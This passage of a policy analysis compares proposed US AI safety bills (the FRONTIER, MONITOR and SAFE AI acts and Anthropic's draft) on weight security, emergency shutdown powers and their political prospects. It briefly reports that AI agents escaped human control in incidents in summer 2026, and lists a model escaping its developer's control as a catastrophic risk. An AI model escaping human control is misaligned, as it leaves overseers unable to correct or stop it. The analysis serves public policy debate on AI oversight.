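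The bill is less clear about how strong the defences must be. A new Commerce official, the under secretary for AI security, would set "minimum requirements" for the plans, and these must address weight security. The government could read that as permission to demand SL3 or SL4. A lab could answer that the official may only decide which topics a plan covers, because the bill calls for information about how the company protects its weights but specifies no level of protection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which supports the lab's reading.

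Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The organisation could recommend better protection for the weights, and the developer would have to reply within 14 days. The July text penalises failing to reply, but does not clearly penalise replying and rejecting the recommendation.

The emergency powers contain the strongest provision for weight security. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This generally means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The secretary could also make a restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". An order could therefore bar a lab from running its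 model until it moved the weights somewhere safer.

However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, but the emergency power does not cover storage. If a lab stopped using a model and kept the file on a poorly guarded server, the secretary would have trouble ordering the lab to do anything.

The bill also gives labs more protection than they had in June 2026. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the lab could then go to the federal district court in Washington. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would bar the government from using any other federal power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use export law for that purpose, though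 officials might get around the limit by describing the danger differently.

The summary lists no duty to vet employees, exclude foreign nationals or keep research secret. The bill does require privately held developers to name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more, which resembles the first step in a foreign-ownership review. Its definition of a developer leaves out cloud companies that only store someone else's weights.

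### The hypothetical lab under the July text

Suppose Congress passed the July version and the president signed it on 1 March 2027. The hypothetical lab, with $8 billion in annual revenue and $12 billion in AI costs over three years, would count as very large. The under secretary would have until 28 August to write the minimum requirements, and the lab would have until 1 March 2028 to publish its plan.

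The lab writes in its plan that it will keep the 2-terabyte file on its main cluster, log every access and cut the number of people with access from 400 to 150. The auditor finds that 210 people can still open the file. The lab is breaking its plan, so the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million a day and ask a court to enforce the limit. If neither the plan nor the minimum requirements had limited the number of people with access, all 400 could have kept it.

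Then the lab finds a foreign intruder on its network and reports it within 72 hours. The commerce secretary concludes that the thieves could soon use the model for a cyberattack that kills people, and forbids the lab to run the model until its file is in a hardened site. The provisional and final orders together could last 135 days, long enough for a 90-day move if the lab can find a site. Ignoring them could cost the lab $10 million a day. But at the hearing, the lab would ask how stopping it from running the model reduces the danger from a copy the thieves may already have. The secretary would do better to answer that the intruder might come back for the next version.

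### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate it. Of the three proposals, this is the closest to a reactor licence, but it would license a model's release rather than its operation, which is what the NRC licenses for a plant. Approval at release could come too late to prevent theft, since spies can steal a model months before its developer wants to release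 it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the NRC's resident inspectors, to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

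Hashim and colleagues describe how these two proposals treat testing, release and the pace of development, but not how they treat the storage of weights. The SAFE AI Act's powers could plausibly cover storage, depending on how its text defines safety. An evaluator working inside a lab would at least be well placed to notice if hundreds of people could copy the weights.

Anthropic's proposal has a narrower trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's report that the company circulated a confidential draft in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's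 control. The draft does not list theft, though a thief might use a stolen model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety plan | Get approval before release | Meet government safety standards | Undergo periodic evaluations |
| Who checks | Outside auditors and verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom labs may pay |
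| Stronger state laws | Blocked in some areas in July, kept in the revision | Kept | Kept | Some overridden |

Delay would make all of these less useful against an immediate threat. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The power to halt a dangerous model is an exception and would start almost at once.

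### The case for mandates

Supporters argue that voluntary promises have already failed. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human control. The groups complained that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own security commitments. That complaint applies directly to the protection of weights.

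In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy, a Utah Republican, argued more modestly that companies should show they had "done their homework" before wide release, that an outsider should check their work, and that states should have room to write their own rules.

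A rule that binds every leading lab at once would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of strong security, at least against American rivals.

### The case for caution

Some lawmakers who support federal rules want them to be light and uniform. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". His co-sponsor Scott Franklin wanted to regulate only the few companies building the most advanced models. Both presented a single national standard as better than a patchwork of state laws.

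That preference has divided people who otherwise agree. The July bill grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, was more favourable to the July version, which still blocked new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally let states regulate how people use AI.

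Security rules could also drive away talent. If Congress excluded foreign nationals from work on the weights, some of them could take what they know to a competitor abroad. Long vetting delays might have a similar effect, because a good researcher who cannot start work for eight months can probably find another job. Individual checks would reduce these losses but not remove them.

Opponents also fear favouritism. A regulator that can block one company's model has power over its rivals too, and officials treated Anthropic differently from its competitors in June 2026. Published standards and court review would make favouritism harder. Rules can also favour large companies unintentionally, because a start-up may not be able to afford a hardened site. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds are meant to prevent this, though they would also exempt a small company that trained a powerful model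 cheaply.

A duty to keep weights secret would end the business of companies that publish theirs. The July text avoids this by requiring protection only for nonpublic weights. A licensing law would be harder on open models, because published weights can't be recalled and a cautious official might therefore refuse permission from the start.

### Where the labs stand

Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), but they do not all want the same thing. Anthropic told Politico that its draft bill contained sensible policies it had promoted since June. Hashim replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’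 approach*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthropic had reason to want a high bar, because Commerce had shut down two of its models in June with almost no explanation. It could support regulation and still want officials to prove their case. According to Hashim and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called in early December for standards to keep people in control of AI. That general call commits OpenAI to much less than a bill would.

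### Votes, the president's signature and the calendar

Congress made little progress before the election. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

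Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would ordinarily become its chair. In October she proposed mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Her party will decide which bills get hearings, but most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and she is a House member.

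President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would need two thirds of each house to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved closer to regulation in practice. Its Super Intelligence Force told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models.

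Trump may still prefer the informal system. He can now press a lab to delay a model without publishing a standard or defending the decision at a hearing, and the July FRONTIER Act would take away some of that freedom. A law about theft might be easier for him to accept, since it would target foreign spies and let him keep control over releases.

The current Congress ends soon, on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law dies with it, so sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would have to reintroduce them. If Congress sends the president a bill in its last days and then adjourns, he can kill it by not signing it within ten days, excluding Sundays.

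The Defense Production Act's main powers expire on 11 December, and H.R. 7688 would renew them without creating a security standard for labs. The annual defence bill is more likely to include one. Congress used it to pass section 1513, and a future version could extend that section's requirements from military contractors to every leading lab. But the armed services committees would then be regulating companies that sell nothing to the military, and other committees would probably object.
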